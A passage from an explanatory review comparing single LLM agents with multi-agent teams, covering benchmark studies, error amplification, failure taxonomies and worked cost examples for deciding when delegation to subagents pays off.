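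Every team design did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at Minecraft planning. Decentralised teams had the highest scores on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%), but they beat a single agent by only about three points on each. Averaged over all designs and benchmarks, teams and single agents did about equally well.

The agents' records show the reasons for the two extremes. In a merger analysis, one subagent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings, and a third at the effect on operations. A single agent had to search these one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, even though looking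 up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when a team would help. It suggests that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The results on SWE-bench Verified and PlanCraft fit this pattern. However, a team did not always help when a single agent's score was low. The centralised team did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench and no better on BrowseComp-Plus. The term behind the threshold also lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks, so the 45% figure is only a rough guide.

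All designs had the same tools and task instructions, and Kim and colleagues say they also had the same budget of reasoning tokens. But the paper's figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents, perhaps because the budget did not cover all the coordination. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses are more striking, and their gains in finance are less clearly due to teamwork. The two programming benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so the small differences on them are weak evidence.

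### Errors with and without a central check

In the paper's best-known figures, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues also compared the share of tasks that failed, and teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. A team could not fail 17 times as often, because single agents already failed more than half of the tasks on average.

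| Design | Error amplification in the records | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 44.3 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 11.4 |

Other measurements also suggest that agents benefit from checking one another's work. The three designs in which agents communicated made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams forgot or ignored earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. An orchestrator that combines several reports can evidently notice omissions, although it can also cause them.

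But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the check, because centralised teams also divide the task differently from independent teams and work for more rounds. The aggregator in the independent teams could not take a majority vote, which would have removed some errors with little extra computation. The Terminal-Bench results also show that making fewer factual errors did not always lead to finishing more tasks. Hybrid teams have a central check too, but misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and similar coordination problems caused 12.4% of their errors, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

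### How failed teams go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in seven multi-agent systems. Human experts read records of the agents' work and identified 14 types of failure. Agreement between the experts was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled most of the 1,642 records in the larger collection.

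| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design, including specification | 44.2% | Disobeying the task, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking the result too little or not at all |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verification failure in a sequence of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

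Fewer than a quarter of the failures concerned verification, so a better final check would leave many causes of failure in place, although it might catch some of their effects. The shares do not show how much replacing the team with a single agent would help, because a single agent can also disobey instructions or repeat a step.

The failures may also differ in other kinds of team. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When every agent keeps its own private context, some failures on their list no longer arise, but others appear. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has an ability it needs.

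*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the ways communication breaks down when agents deliberate over several rounds. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so we can't tell how often the same failures occur in teams that succeed.

### Newer models with real delegation tools

Most of these results are for models from 2024 and 2025. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 166 office-style tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation about them. Each model did every task once alone and once with the option of delegating to specialised subagents, using the same harness and basic tools both times. Models that delegated could use more computation, because each subagent had its own allowance of up to 100 steps.

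The effect of subagents varied greatly between models. Kimi K3 solved 10.2 percentage points more tasks with subagents and cost $0.40 less per task. Qwen3.8-Max gained the same 10.2 points but cost $1.00 more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved fewer tasks with subagents and cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose by $4.20 per task.

Part of the difference lies in when the models delegated. The researchers judged beforehand that 77 of the tasks did not need subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of these and Kimi K3 on 16.8%. But delegating rarely did not guarantee good results, since MiniMax-M3 delegated on only 9.0% and still did worse on the tasks it delegated than it did alone.

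Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a plan that specified when to delegate and what to delegate. When it delegated, it solved about as many tasks as it did alone. On the tasks it completed, it needed about 13% fewer critical steps (a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run in parallel) but, judging by the published scores, cost about 3.2 times as much.

The researchers then compared all 1,328 pairs of runs and judged that the option to delegate had helped in 625 and hurt in 703. The main agent had not delegated anything in 305 of the 625. Ding and colleagues suggest that the different instructions sometimes led the model to a better way of working alone. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain many of these cases, especially since the main agent also worked alone in 254 of the 703 pairs that went worse. When subagents helped, it was mostly by keeping bulky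 material out of the main context or working in parallel.

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with an average of 50.5, while the best single agent, GPT-5 mini, scored 24.4. This is a poor measure of what a team adds, because the single agents ran on weaker models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both roles:

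| Task | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about many long documents | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Broad web searches | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Difficult mathematics | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Downloading files | 40.1 | 34.3 |
| Finding the cause of a system failure | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 23.8 | 33.1 |

The largest gain came on sets of documents with an average length of more than 200,000 tokens, where dividing the text could reduce how much each agent had to keep in context. Haiku did worse as an orchestrator when the task was downloading a list of files, although that work looks just as easy to divide. GPT-5.4 scored 87.8 on the same task, so a weak orchestrator can do badly even on a task that suits a team.

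Even this comparison is unequal. When Haiku was the orchestrator, it could choose subagents that ran on other models, but it could not use tools itself and did not see all of the task's context. Gao and colleagues recorded costs but did not keep them equal.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also cites a more closely matched comparison, a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents had the same tools and context as multi-agent workflows. The single agents often performed as well at lower cost.

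| Comparison | Information and tools | Model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not reported | Opus alone; Opus with Sonnet subagents | Not equal |
| Kim and colleagues | Same tools and instructions | Same in the main tests | Same stated budget, but teams seem to have used more |
| Ding and colleagues | Same basic tools | Same | Not equal, but costs reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Not equal | Mostly different | Not equal, but costs reported |

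### Which tasks suit a team?

A team works best on a large search with separate parts. If the task is to find the directors of many companies, for example, subagents can research different companies without knowing what the others have found, and a mistake about one company does not spread to the rest. But in *Lost in Delegation*, single agents did better than teams on lists of up to five recent facts, which were separate but fit easily in one context. A team makes more sense when the material would crowd a single context or the user needs the answer soon. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90%.

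When the parts of a task constrain one another, each agent needs information about decisions the others are still making. The orchestrator can settle some of these decisions in advance, but in software many come up only during the work. An agent that writes all the code has this information because it makes the decisions itself. This is the strongest reason for letting only one agent write, even if others search the code or review the result.

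A long chain of dependent steps leaves little to do in parallel, so dividing it among agents only adds handoffs. If a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the agent completes the whole chain 82% of the time. If five handoffs are added and each preserves everything the next agent needs 97% of the time, the success rate falls to 70%. A check between steps could recover some of this loss. Handoffs may be unavoidable when the chain is too long for one agent's context, but then the agents should pass on files and original records where they can.

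When a task has a reliable test that is easy to run, a team can do better by making several attempts and keeping one that passes. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of four succeeds 76% of the time. Without a test, picking one of the four at random still succeeds only 30% of the time. Yan similarly notes that the widely publicised projects in which many agents built a web browser or a C compiler had a simple, verifiable measure of success, which most real software lacks. A single agent could also make four attempts in turn, so much of the team's advantage here is speed.

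### Two tasks with prices attached

Two examples show how these differences affect the choice. The success rates and prices are assumptions, but Anthropic's figures imply the token ratio used here, in which the team uses 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent.

In the first example, an analyst needs the current directors of 60 companies. One agent costs $4 to run and gets 36 companies right before its context becomes crowded. A team costs $15 and gets 54 right. The analyst checks every entry in either case, and correcting a wrong one takes $10 worth of time.

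In the second case, a developer wants to change how a company merges duplicate customer records. The change affects the function that removes duplicates, the import screen and the billing code, which must all follow the same rule about which record survives. One agent costs $4 and succeeds 85% of the time. A team of three writers costs $15, and each of its three handoffs has a 95% chance of conveying the rule correctly, so it succeeds 0.85 × 0.95³ = 73% of the time. One writer with a reviewer costs $5, and the reviewer prevents a third of the writer's failures. Each remaining failure costs $500 to repair, whichever option the developer chooses.

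| Task and design | Running cost | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors, one agent | $4 | $240 | $244 |
| Directors, team | $15 | $60 | $75 |
| Customer records, one agent | $4 | $75 | $79 |
| Customer records, three writers | $15 | $136 | $151 |
| Customer records, one writer and a reviewer | $5 | $50 | $55 |

For the directors, the team is worth its extra $11 if it gets at least two more companies right than one agent does. But if the list were easy enough for one agent to get 75% right and the team got 66%, as with the recent facts in *Lost in Delegation*, the team would cost about $65 more overall. For the customer records, three writers would cost $11 more than one agent even if their handoffs lost no information, so they would be worth using only if the time saved were worth more than $11 to the company.

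Developers can replace these assumptions with measurements by running both designs on tasks they have already completed. Anthropic began testing its research system with about 20 queries. That was enough because early changes often had large effects, such as raising a success rate from 30% to 80%. Twenty tasks would not reliably distinguish 85% from 73% in the customer-records example, even though that difference would reduce expected repair costs by $61 per task.
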